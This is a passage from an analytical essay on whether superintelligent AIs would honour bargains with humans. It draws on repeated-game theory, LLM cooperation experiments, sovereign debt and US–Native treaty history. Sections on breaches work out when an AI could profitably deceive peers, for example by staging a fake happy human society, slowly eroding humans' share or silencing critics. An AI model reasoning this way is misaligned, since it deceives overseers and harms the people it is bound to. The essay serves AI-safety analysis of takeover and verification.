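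With private observation, each peer knows only what it has seen. One peer may see the AI drive humans off a planet without knowing whether any other peer saw it.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that these differences can determine whether agents cooperate in a donation game. In each round, a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and no two agents meet twice. Self-interested agents never give if only the donor and recipient see the decision, but they can keep giving indefinitely if everyone sees it and the discount factor is at least c/b. Gossip can work just as well if recipients truthfully announce what their donors did and later donors act on the announcements. In every version, though, nobody giving is also a stable outcome.

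### Cheating as a contagion

Private observation can sometimes be enough if the same agents keep meeting. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. Pei (2023) describes the mechanism in *Lecture 16*, a set of course slides. Members pair up at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, without learning who their partners are. Everyone cooperates at first, but anyone who cheats or is cheated then cheats every later partner.

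The number of cheats therefore almost doubles each round at first. A single betrayal takes about 13 rounds to spread through a thousand members and about 24 through a million. It then hurts the member who started it, so a sufficiently patient member won't start it.

Victims have a reason not to pass the cheating on. A member who meets a cheat in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. It could slow a collapse that will eventually hurt it too by continuing to cooperate for a while. Kandori's solution requires that a member lose a lot by cooperating with a cheat, and the necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows. The arrangement is also fragile, because one mistake ends cooperation for good.

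In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) avoided both problems by adding a public lottery after each round that sometimes triggers an amnesty. Everyone then goes back to cooperating, so an accidental betrayal does only temporary damage. The amnesties are just frequent enough that an honest member would neither gain nor lose by starting to cheat. Once cheating has begun to spread, one more act of cheating makes less difference, so a victim does better by cheating others in turn.

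Ellison also showed that members don't need the lottery if they are patient enough. They can divide their dealings into several separate games and play them in turn so that, for instance, a member who met a cheat on a Monday would retaliate only on Mondays. This softens the punishment in much the same way as an amnesty.

Contagion would do little for humans, though, because it starts with the victim. A cheated member retaliates by hurting its next partner, but humans could no longer hurt any of the AIs. A peer that saw the breach would have to start the contagion for them, and it would have little reason to. Pei makes the related point that a buyer who has met one dishonest seller still has good reason to buy from the next, who is probably honest. A peer that saw one AI betray humans could likewise keep dealing with all the others.

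Kandori's other main result is more promising for humans. A community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, and the community updates these labels systematically. A label might record whether an AI had kept its bargains with humans. Someone would have to maintain the labels, and the AIs would have to agree to act on them.

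### A few members who always cheat

Wolitzky doubts that contagion works in large groups, because they are likely to contain a few members who cheat whatever happens. If each member has a 1 percent chance of being such a cheat, the chance that a group contains none is 95 percent for a group of five and less than 1 percent for a group of 500. Ellison's amnesties can deal with occasional accidents, since everyone cooperates again afterwards, but a member who always cheats restarts the contagion at once.

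Wolitzky and the economist Takuo Sugaya proved that when members can't recognize each other, a small fixed chance that each member is such a cheat is enough to destroy almost all cooperation in a large enough group, however patient its members are. An ordinary member could always imitate a committed cheat, and would do about as well as the real ones, because one extra cheat in a large group hardly changes how anyone else behaves. Ordinary members must therefore already do at least roughly as well as cheats, or they would start cheating too. But cheats take advantage of everyone who cooperates, so the two groups can do equally well only if almost nobody cooperates.

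Superintelligences could probably recognize each other. Pairs that met often could then punish each other directly, but that would protect only their bargains with each other. If each AI had so many peers that it rarely met the same one twice, recognition wouldn't be enough. An AI would learn how only one partner behaved at each meeting, so the time it needed to learn about everyone would grow with the size of the group. Punishment would then come too late to deter cheating.

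Gossip can solve this problem. When two members meet, they can exchange opinions about everyone else, so each conversation carries more information as the group grows. Cooperation can then survive unless the group is so large that news takes too long to spread.

Seeing a partner's record can also support cooperation directly. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study players who see a few of each partner's past actions before interacting. They agree that committed cheats undermine the earlier mechanisms, but find a combination of strategies that sustains cooperation anyway. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, find a version of contagion that tolerates errors, although players gain less from it as errors become more common.

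The kind of punishment matters too. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show that a large group containing a few committed cheats can sustain cooperation only if it can hurt the cheats without hurting everyone else as much. In one of their examples, a group can't fund a shared project by having members reward those who contribute, but it can by fining those who don't. Peers that stopped trading with a promise-breaker might meet this condition, but a war that damaged all the AIs about equally would not.

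### How much information a large group needs

An alarm that sounds whenever anyone cheats could deter cheating in a group of any size if nobody ever set it off by accident, because each member would know that its own cheating would trigger it. But suppose each member has a 1 percent chance a year of setting it off by mistake. A group of five would have a false alarm in about 5 percent of years, and a group of 500 in more than 99 percent. In the larger group, the alarm would sound nearly every year whatever any one member did, so it would not deter anyone.

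Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, turn this problem into a general limit. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity C, which is the most information that the signals in one period can carry about what individual members did. With N members and a discount factor δ, cooperation fails when

C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ,

or equivalently when (1 − δ)N/C is large. In words, the monitoring capacity per member must not be much smaller than the discount rate, which is the rate at which members discount the future. If it is, members on average do little more than what suits them in the short run. The result assumes that chance affects each member's observed conduct separately and that the stakes for any one member have an upper limit. It holds for private as well as public signals.

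If the number of peers doubles, either the monitoring capacity must double or the discount rate must halve to keep this ratio the same. Capacity grows automatically if each AI has a separate record, but not if everyone relies on a single total. Suppose 500 AIs each owe humans a small share of resources. Humanity's total wealth would reveal a shortfall but not which AI had stopped contributing, so humans would need a separate account for each AI.

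Large groups of people have managed to monitor and punish individual members. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel of more than 7,000 members, which checks each producer's sales and can fine rule-breakers or impound their syrup. Collective punishment, such as a price war, would work only if members were almost impossibly patient, because the patience required grows exponentially with the size of the group.

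The base example shows roughly how the limit works. Suppose inspectors can audit only five AIs a year, chosen at random, and that they publish the results. An AI that has stopped paying humans goes unnoticed until it is audited, after which every peer permanently withdraws the usual 40 percent of its dealings with that AI. In the yearly limit, v is replaced by p/(1 − δ(1 − p)), where p is the AI's chance of being audited each year. The table keeps the peer surplus at 10 units and δ at 0.99.

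| AIs with bargains | Chance of an audit each year | Largest yearly cost an AI will bear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.96 |
| 50 | 10% | 3.63 |
| 500 | 1% | 1.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.36 |

The limit falls sharply once the chance of an audit drops below the AI's discount rate of 1 percent. Above that rate, even rare audits work well, because an AI that stops paying has to escape detection every year afterward.

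Patience also matters more when detection is slow. With 500 AIs, the limit rises from 0.33 units a year at δ = 0.9 to 3.64 at δ = 0.999, whereas patience barely changed the yearly limit when peers learned of a breach immediately. Slow detection also makes the end of the multipolar world a bigger danger. At an end risk of 5 percent a year, the limit with 500 AIs falls from 1.99 to 0.55, because the AI may no longer have peers by the time it is audited.

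If there are only three or four peers, they can probably watch each other closely enough, but it may be much harder for them to tell whether humans are getting what the AI promised.

### What a breach would look like from outside

Some breaches would be obvious. If an AI had promised to leave the solar system to humans and then dismantled the Earth, any peer with a telescope could see it.

Slow erosion is harder to notice. An AI could reduce the humans' share by 1 percent a year, which might look like an ordinary fluctuation. After 69 years half of the share would be gone, but the peers would not have seen anything that looked like a betrayal in any single year.

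The terms of a bargain might also be unclear. If an AI promised humans a tenth of its resources, it might later argue that the promise didn't include stars it reached after the agreement. Peers could know what it had done and still disagree about whether it had broken the promise. An agreement that humans wrote before superintelligence existed would probably leave many such questions open.

Human well-being is even harder to judge, because a superintelligence might be able to change what people want or what they dare to say. A visiting peer could find contented people who had lost nearly everything the AI promised them. It might also find convincing recordings and messages but no people.

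If peers know that such evidence is easy to fake, they will give it little weight. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the AI has kept its bargain. They would certainly see signs of happy humans if it had, and would have a 90 percent chance of seeing them if it hadn't. Seeing these signs should raise their confidence only to about 53 percent. Rivals could also forge evidence of a breach, so peers would have reason to doubt that too.

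Deceiving its peers is worthwhile for an AI only if it would lose less that way than by keeping the bargain. In the base example, an AI that openly breaks the bargain saves 1 unit a year and loses 1.98, so it keeps the bargain. Suppose it could use 0.3 units a year to stage a happy human society and reduce each peer's chance of learning the truth to 0.1. It would then save 0.7 units and lose 0.396, so it would break the bargain. It would keep the bargain only if staging took more than about 0.6 units a year.

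The deception would also have to last. If each peer had a 1 percent chance each year of discovering the truth, a patient AI would expect to lose about as much as it would by openly breaking the bargain. New inspectors with better instruments would therefore be a serious threat to it, especially if they could also examine old evidence.

Humans would know about many breaches before any peer did, and they would have good reason to complain. Recipients play this role in the donation game with gossip. But people who depend on an AI for their income may be afraid to accuse it. Wolitzky describes a mild version of this problem on eBay, where in 2006 and 2007 sellers often retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings by rating them badly in return. Probably for this reason, eBay switched in 2008 to a system in which only sellers receive ratings. A superintelligence could punish its critics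 far more severely, or cut off their contact with its peers.

Humans would therefore do better to ask for things that peers can check without trusting either side. A promise by the AI to stay out of a region of space is easier to verify than a promise that people will flourish. The agreement could also give peers a standing right to visit and talk to people privately. Both provisions make a breach harder to hide, though neither guarantees that people will be treated well.

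### Reading minds instead of records

Peers that can inspect an AI's mind may not need any record of how it treated humans. The main objection to relying on inspection is that it could expose an AI's plans and weaknesses to a potential enemy whose strength it may not know. A more advanced AI might also show a harmless-looking mind while hiding its real goals. AIs that distrusted each other might therefore prefer to rely on conduct they could observe from outside, such as how each treats humans. An AI could open its dealings with humans to inspection while keeping the rest of its mind closed.

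This objection is strongest when AIs first meet and know little about each other. A few superintelligences that had coexisted for centuries would have had time to develop safer methods, such as inspecting only the parts of a mind relevant to a particular deal. Mind-reading could then gradually replace records in the kind of lasting community where reputation would otherwise work best.

### Experiments with language models

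Researchers have started to test whether current AIs respond to each other's records. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of the same language model play a donation game for 12 rounds. Donors could give away part of their resources, and recipients got double what was given. No pair met twice, but each donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The richest half then survived into the next generation, and newcomers received the survivors' strategies as advice.

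Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs out of five. Agents based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly. With the visible chain shortened from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. Small differences at the start may also have mattered, since the successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 percent and the two failures with 44 and 47 percent.

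More recent models don't always benefit from longer records. *CoopEval* tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where cheating pays in the short run. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 when they played only once. They averaged 32 when they changed partners and could see each new partner's recent actions. The average fell to 23 when they could also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. When they played repeatedly with the same partner, they averaged 59.

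The agents also went from playing once to playing repeatedly, so the rise from 7 to 32 doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. The models punished bad records, cheating 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had cheated in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record yet, so an agent with a good record would have had some reason to discard it and start again under a new name.

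Zhu and colleagues come closer to comparing hidden and visible conduct. They tested eight models in games where agents could not repay each other directly. In the donation game without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never donated, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8 percent of the time, and GPT-4o Mini 36 percent. When witnesses could gossip by broadcasting messages about what they had seen, cooperation consistently increased and the agents gradually shut out persistent cheats. Reasoning models followed their incentives more closely, cooperating only when a good reputation would benefit them, while ordinary chat models sometimes gave even when they gained nothing from it.

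That pattern fits the assumption that a calculating superintelligence would behave well only when its peers could find out. The agents in the experiment could filter out some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience, but a superintelligence's peers could not do this if they had no dealings with humans. They might also lack a public forum. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes agents that gossip privately, each deciding after an encounter whether to talk about it and whom to tell.

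In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) test the effect of visibility more directly. They tell a model either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous, and measure how much more often it cooperates when the choice is visible. They also vary the partner's reputation score. They use small models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In a separate part of the test with longer games, reasoning models tended to favor immediate gains, but several became more willing to return cooperation after a brief reminder to maximize their total payoff.

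None of these experiments tested how AIs react to the mistreatment of humans. The victims were other players in the game, so an agent that saw a partner's bad record could easily infer that it might be treated the same way. A closer test would show an agent how a potential partner had treated humans who could no longer help or harm either agent, and measure whether the agent became less willing to deal with that partner.

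## Whether betraying humans counts against an AI among its peers

A peer that learns of a broken bargain with humans may decide that the matter doesn't concern it. In the base example, peers that find out withdraw 40 percent of their dealings (q = 0.4), so the AI will give up as much as 1.98 units a year to keep their goodwill. If they withdrew only 10 percent, the limit would be 0.495 units, and the AI would break a bargain that required it to give up 1 unit a year. It would break that bargain even if discovery were certain, because the limit would rise only to 0.99. With an even chance of discovery, peers would have to withdraw a little over 20 percent of their dealings for the AI to keep the bargain.

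Yudkowsky and Soares expect that betraying humans would barely count against an AI among its peers. Assadi expects it to count enough to protect humans even after they have stopped doing any useful work. Both arguments have several premises, some much stronger than others.

### The farmer and the hen

The argument for a low spillover, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, runs roughly as follows.

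1. AIs can respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. Two AIs can agree on what belongs to each of them, and agree to negotiate before touching the other's things. Nothing in that agreement requires them to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans.
2. A peer won't predict how an AI will treat it from how that AI treats humans. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that he is a thief.
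3. All the AIs would prefer a rule that leaves humans out, because it gives them more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares call the alternative a "joint hallucination" in which slow-moving primates control almost everything on Earth.

Human behavior offers some support for the view that an AI's peers might not hold betraying humans against it. Our laws protect pets and some ecosystems, but only because people happen to value them. Nobody respected the dodo's property, and until fairly recently, people often ignored the property of other human cultures too.

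Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make every big decision by running across a board with the options written on it, and they own most of the property. It is easy to predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, even though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end.

The mouse city is a better argument against human rule than against human property, because a bargain for a share of resources doesn't require AIs to take orders from humans. The city's human residents could also take everything from the mice without making their own homes less secure. Assadi denies that AIs could do this to humans without making their own property less secure.

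### The fear of being next

Assadi needs more premises, because he has to explain why AIs would care about property they could easily take.

1. Complex economies need secure property.
2. Property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, and this doesn't require affection or equal strength.
3. Seizing human property would weaken that expectation for AIs as well.
4. Every AI has something to lose, because it could one day be in the humans' position, or could depend on others who will be.
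5. No alternative rule would suit the AIs better.

Assadi's main evidence that economies need secure property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and St. Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. He acknowledges in his essay that a world war and a civil war contributed to this.

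As evidence that property doesn't depend on human instincts, he points to hunter-gatherers. A skilled hunter who kept his kills for himself would face ridicule, then ostracism, and sometimes murder. If people lived that way for most of their history, respect for large private fortunes is probably not innate. It spread because it was useful, so AIs might adopt it for the same reason.

Hanson's slippery slope, in which each robbery makes the next one easier to organize, supports the third and fourth premises. The fear this creates is one drawback of the first robbery. Organizing a majority also takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The robbery is riskier still if the victims are well integrated into society, because they will hear of the plan early and can then retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest a different group to rob.

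Hanson's 1994 essay called such revolts rare. A commenter on Hanson's later post objected that genocide has been far from rare in the past two centuries. The essay had partly anticipated this objection by observing that violence is more common between groups that live apart or differ in culture. Its argument therefore depends on AIs and humans not becoming two such groups, which they easily could.

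The precedent argument can also fail when one AI acts alone. Suppose there are eleven AIs, and a single breach makes all of them more cautious, so that together they lose 3 units a year. If they share the loss equally, the AI that broke its bargain loses only 0.27 units and saves 1, so it gains even though the group is worse off. If all eleven broke their bargains and the damage added up, each would save 1 unit and lose 3. Fear of a precedent is therefore a better reason for AIs not to rob humans together than for one AI not to do it alone. To deter one AI, its peers have to direct their caution at that AI in particular.

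### Hens can't make agreements

Comparing an AI that betrays humans to a farmer who takes a hen's egg is less apt than it first appears, because the farmer hasn't broken a promise to the hen, whereas humans could have a bargain with the AI.

Grace (2023) examines a similar comparison, the remark that AIs won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so it might work for around $5 of sugar. It could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that, and it could reach the insides of pipes, which humans can't. The reason people don't hire ants is that they can't tell the ants what the job is or that they'll get sugar for doing it. Even offering ants honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house would benefit both sides, if the ants could understand the offer.

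AIs can already talk to humans, so this obstacle won't apply to them. Grace concedes that another obstacle might, because humans may eventually have no skill that AIs lack, whereas ants can do many things that humans can't. Being able to communicate therefore makes a bargain possible but doesn't give the AI a reason to keep it.

Betraying humans does give an AI's peers evidence about it. Suppose a farmer promises a neighbor's young daughter a dozen eggs for feeding his hens all week, then keeps the eggs. Another farmer who was about to lend him a tractor on a handshake might reconsider. But one with a signed contract and a good lawyer would probably carry on as before, having learned only that the man cheats children. Many onlookers would also shun him because they care about the girl, and AIs might not have that motive. So leaving the promise out of the hen comparison is a mistake, but the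 comparison's conclusion could still be mostly right.

Filan challenged Assadi with another argument about animals. Pigs can't understand a company, but in some sense they understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. If fear of setting a precedent were an effective deterrent, people would spare pigs so that future AIs would spare people.

Assadi answered that pigs don't respect such a rule themselves, since animals kill each other and sometimes kill humans. Filan replied that the argument depends on humans worrying about how something stronger will treat them, not on what the pigs do. Assadi then said that most people have never thought about future AIs, while every AI will know that more advanced ones are coming.

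People who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about future AIs. Filan was pretty sure that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population, but that most of them still aren't vegetarian. This is modest evidence against Assadi, because even people who know the argument mostly don't act on it. The evidence is only modest because one person's diet sets almost no precedent, and because humans have never had a working agreement with animals to break.

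### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Assadi thinks property can be secure despite a gap in ability. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people using software and legal structures that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. Filan summed this up as the rule that you get whatever level of property rights you can understand. Assadi agreed, provided that both parties "originated in the same system of property rights".

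Filan doubted that humans already have every important kind of coordination. Language and trade separated humans from other animals, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap in coordination remained. For example, AIs might run accurate simulations of each other before agreeing to a deal. Assadi replied that such a leap might never come, or that humans might upgrade themselves enough to take part. If only some AIs made the leap, the others would have the same reason to worry that humans do.

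A bigger problem with the example is that Amazon has reasons not to take the cart even if it doesn't worry about setting a precedent. The seller could call the police, who are backed by a state much stronger than Amazon. He can also vote, and Amazon's managers would find theft from a street vendor embarrassing. The cart is also worth almost nothing to Amazon, while humans currently own nearly all the land, factories and computers that AIs would want. By Hanson's reasoning, humans are a large enough target to be worth the trouble of organizing against. They might be safer later, when their property is a tiny part of a much larger economy, but a bargain for a lasting fraction of the universe would keep them a tempting target.

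### What Alaska leaves out

In Assadi's Alaska example, no stronger authority constrains the other states, since they could change the law. But Filan pointed out that Alaskans would fight and that some of them own guns, which gives the other states a reason for restraint besides the fear of being next and that fear's effect on investment.

Replacing the Alaskans with humans who produce nothing weakens each of these restraints. Humans might still be able to do some damage, as insurgents often do against stronger armies, although Assadi didn't want to rely on this. Taking their property wouldn't make them work less, because they don't work. The collapse under War Communism is weak evidence about taking from people who only collect rent, because the Bolsheviks took from farmers and factory owners whose work the country needed.

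The AIs' fear of being next remains, but it depends on their seeing a resemblance between themselves and humans. An AI that expects to become obsolete resembles humans in this way, and if it is patient, the prospect matters to it even when it is distant. If an AI has a 2 percent chance of becoming obsolete each year and an annual discount factor of 0.99, about two-thirds of its discounted future comes, on average, after it becomes obsolete. At 0.1 percent a year, the share is about 9 percent. So in a fast-changing economy, many AIs would have a large stake in how others treat owners who no longer work.

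Retirees are a closer comparison than Alaskans, because they mostly don't produce anything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that Americans who earn six figures give roughly 20 percent of their income to old people. They pay because it is easier than becoming outlaws or moving abroad, not out of love for strangers. If the rate were 99 percent, they might break the law or leave. Patel hopes that AIs will accept a similar tax to support humans.

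But retirees can vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old. A critic commenting on Patel's essay added that governments have always needed human labor, which gives them a reason to look after people. The critic thought that groups rarely or never kept political power after losing all their economic power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. No case on either side separates the fear of precedent from these other reasons, so it is hard to tell how strong that fear is alone.

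### One reputation or several

A general reputation is a single record that every partner consults before every kind of deal. Reputations can also be partial, with separate records for different kinds of partners or deals, so a bank might trust a man whose friends don't. In the model, q would be 1 if an AI's reputation were perfectly general, and 0 if its treatment of humans had no effect on whether other AIs trusted it.

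Economists have debated this distinction in work on government debt. Lenders usually can't seize much from a foreign government that refuses to pay, so economists often explain repayment by the government's desire to borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argue that this motive cannot support any lending to a small country.

Suppose, for example, that a country owes $100 million at 5 percent interest, and its lenders will never let it owe more. In a good year it pays $25 million, which covers the interest and reduces the debt to $80 million. In the bad year that follows, it pays $4 million in interest and borrows $20 million, so it has $16 million extra to spend.

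Now suppose it defaults in the good year. It keeps $5 million of the money it would have paid and puts the other $20 million in a foreign bank at 5 percent. In the bad year it withdraws $21 million. It is $5 million better off in both years, and it can repeat this forever without needing a loan. Lenders who foresee the default won't lend. Bulow and Rogoff prove a general version, which allows for unpredictable income and requires only that the defaulter can still buy assets and insurance abroad by paying in advance.

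A superintelligence could use the same method with its peers. If they no longer trusted it, it could offer to pay first, or leave a deposit that they would keep if it cheated. They could still trade with it safely, and the only harm to it would be the inconvenience of paying early. This would lower the effective spillover even if every peer concluded that the AI was dishonest. It would work less well for keeping the peace, because a deposit large enough to cover a surprise attack might be most of what the AI owned.

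An AI that pays first also needs its peers to deliver. Kehoe and Cole (1994) show in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* that whether reputation can support sovereign debt depends critically on whether bankers must honor their own contracts with governments. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter relies on a foreign bank that is legally obliged to return its deposit. Superintelligences might have no court to enforce their contracts, and a peer could be tempted to keep the deposit of an AI that nobody trusted. A good reputation would then be worth more, because an AI without one could not safely trade even by paying first.

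Bulow and Rogoff also assume that default affects only a country's reputation as a borrower. They allow that default might damage the country's general image, for instance by setting off a trade war, and that lenders could then lend up to what the trade war would cost the country. Kehoe and Cole (1991), in *Reputation With Multiple Relationships*, argue that reputation can support large loans if a government has several relationships that depend on trust and its partners are unsure what kind of government it is. In *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, Kehoe and Cole (1996) examine what is required for reputation in one relationship to affect others.

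Since a superintelligence no longer needs humans' trust, both sides of the debt dispute imply that it will keep its bargain only if a breach would damage other relationships it values.

Historical evidence on debt is mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite studies from 1987 finding that poorer countries' access to credit didn't seem to depend on their past repayment. Eberhardt (2021), in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, compared four explanations for default using data from 1970 to 2015 and found that reputation was one of the two that mattered most. The other was trouble spreading between countries, which is a different kind of spillover.

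### When onlookers belong to another group

Foreign investment is a more direct test, because it shows how firms react when a government cheats someone from a different group. In May 2009 a fire at a Russian-owned casino in Ukraine killed nine people, and the government ordered every gambling establishment in the country to close. A day later almost half the casinos were open again, including other branches of the Russian firm. Olympic, an Estonian firm with twenty-four casinos, could not legally reopen. It waited twenty-seven days and then sold its business there, claiming about $28 million in lost profits and damages.

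Wellhausen finds in *The Shield of Nationality* that when a government breaks a contract with a foreign firm, it mostly scares off other firms from that firm's country, rather than investors in general as is usually believed. Firms from the same country rely on the same investment treaties and diplomats, so they see the broken contract as a warning. Firms from other countries tend to seem indifferent, even when they are in the same industry, since they may gain from a competitor's loss.

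The indifferent firms had contracts with the same government and could in principle suffer the same treatment. If even they don't react, superintelligences might not react to an AI betraying humans, who are a different kind of being. But firms do respond to risks they share with the victim, so humans would be protected by any AI whose property depended on the same treaties, courts or contracts as theirs.

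Wellhausen (2015), in *Investor–State Disputes*, adds that governments break more contracts when their investors come from a wider range of countries, because they can risk offending one national group at a time. Having many kinds of AI might therefore leave humans less safe if each kind had separate arrangements.

### What would make peers care

A shared legal system is the most obvious way to give AIs and humans the same risks. If AIs had the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose, an AI that broke a contract with a human would breach the same law that AIs use with each other. The colonization of Tasmania, the most plausible case Assadi knows of in which total seizure clearly benefited those who did it, happened under the opposite conditions. The Tasmanians had been cut off for about 12,000 years and had no authorities the Europeans could negotiate with. Assadi expects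 AIs to be more dangerous if a separate and very powerful AI society suddenly meets human society.

AIs and humans who share laws at the start may not share them later. Patel finds it encouraging that American institutions from the 1780s still govern Apple, but humans run both. AIs could gradually move their important dealings into agreements that humans can't read, and leave the old courts to handle human affairs. A breach that came before those courts would then worry the AIs about as much as Olympic's troubles worried the other investors.

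Betraying humans could count more against an AI if its bargain with them takes the same form as bargains between AIs. Suppose AIs commonly pay each other a permanent share of income from land or machines. If humans are owed the same kind of share, an AI that stops paying them casts doubt on every such arrangement. A special pledge to humanity, written before superintelligence existed and unlike anything AIs sign with each other, would be much easier to treat as an exception.

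Mixed ownership makes it harder to betray only humans. Patel expects thousands of firms to become hybrids of human and AI workers, and AIs could also own these firms jointly with humans. *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* argues that when investors can trade public bonds, a government may be less able to treat foreign bondholders worse than its own banks. A default aimed at foreigners will probably hurt some domestic banks that hold the same bonds. An AI that stopped paying dividends on a widely traded share would likewise hurt its peers as well as humans. It could still single humans out if it knew who owned each share, so the protection would be stronger if ownership were hard to trace.

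All these measures blur the line between humans and AIs, and Katja Grace identified that line as the main danger in her argument about law. If the line is obvious, AIs don't need to conspire in secret, because each can expect the others to side against humans. An obvious line also limits how much AIs would fear each other after robbing humans. They could regard the robbery as a special case and a natural place to stop, since no equally clear line would divide the AIs themselves, and Hanson's slippery slope would then end with humans.

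Grace therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, and warns against giving AIs and humans separate laws. This is compatible with Wellhausen's finding that diversity makes breach easier, because Wellhausen's diversity is among national groups of investors, which are distinct and have their own protections. Grace wants categories that overlap, so that nobody can draw a clear line between humans and AIs. Uploads might help, since Filan would count a digital copy of a human as human. Even so, the difference between a biological brain and a computer program is very clear, and it would take many intermediate cases to obscure it.

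Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans just because a line divides them. Most natural divisions don't lead to war, and a conflict could as easily be between two mixed coalitions of humans and AIs. He thinks the line would become dangerous if humans gave AIs no rights, because all AIs would then share a grievance. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804. The United States also broke treaties with Native Americans, treating promises across such a line as less binding than others.

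Peers that care about humans would react to a betrayal even if they had no fear for themselves. Suppose the AI has ten equal peers, and nine of them would withdraw only 10 percent of their dealings with it after learning of a breach. If the tenth cared enough to withdraw completely, the average spillover would be 0.19, and the AI would give up at most 0.94 units a year to keep the bargain, slightly less than the 1 unit it owes humans. With two such peers, the limit would be 1.39 units, and the AI would keep giving humans their 1 unit even though the other eight would barely react.

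## What happened when strong states made promises to weaker peoples

Governments have sometimes faced a choice much like a superintelligence's. They made promises to peoples who could resist them, then grew strong enough to break those promises at little risk. Both sides of the AI dispute cite the treaties between the United States and Native American nations. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argue that the colonizers broke their promises once the tribes could no longer resist because, as in the last round of a game, the tribes would have no later chance to retaliate. Assadi argues that breaking the promises was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting it.

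### Treaties while the tribes were strong

The early United States had good reasons to keep its treaties. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) describes a government that had little money and no standing army, feared an invasion from Canada, and knew that the tribes could side with a European power. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would rather send troops against trespassing settlers than fight an Indian war for them, since the war would cost other citizens a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

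The government often failed to stop the settlers anyway, and in response the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations, by 1786. Before the War of 1812, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh warned an American governor that he would have to join the English unless the United States gave up the land treaties of 1809. It refused, and he fought on the British side. During that war the United States managed to negotiate only one treaty of military alliance with Native nations.

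So betraying one tribe did have consequences for the Americans while other tribes could fight and had a European ally to turn to. Britain only had to want allies against the Americans, whether or not it thought worse of them for breaking their word. Its role resembled that of the rival AI in Thompson's model.

The European rivals gradually left. France sold Louisiana in 1803, Spain gave up Florida in 1819, and Britain settled its claim to Oregon in 1846. According to the National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, Americans saw little need for military alliances with Native peoples once the British had left the Great Lakes. Plains Humanities adds that after 1812 the United States often got consent to treaties only through fraud and duress.

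The settler population was growing too, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Using county data from 1790 to 1871, Carlos and colleagues found that Native land was more likely to pass to the United States in a given decade if a neighboring county had more settlers, even among counties with similar numbers of settlers. The tribes therefore lost their outside allies at about the same time as they lost their own ability to resist, so it is hard to tell how much each loss mattered.

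### Harsher treaties and broken ones

The best quantitative evidence on the treaties comes from the political scientist Arthur Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), which covers almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, including some that Congress rejected. Spirling digitized them, measured how similar their language was, and found that they could be placed on a single scale from mild to harsh, based on how much land and how many resources the tribes gave up.

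Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, examines whether a reform in 1871 changed the terms of agreements between the United States and American Indian tribes. Congress stopped the president from making treaties with tribes, so later agreements also needed the approval of the House of Representatives. Spirling finds that the reform made little difference. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew more powerful and the tribes weakened. Spirling concludes that specific institutions do little for the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power.

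This only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because Spirling measured what the tribes agreed to, not whether the United States kept its word. A harsh treaty that it honored would score worse than a generous one that it broke a year later. The closest parallel for humans is an AI that offers less in each new bargain as it grows stronger. That would be a reason to bargain early, though the AI might not honor the early bargain.

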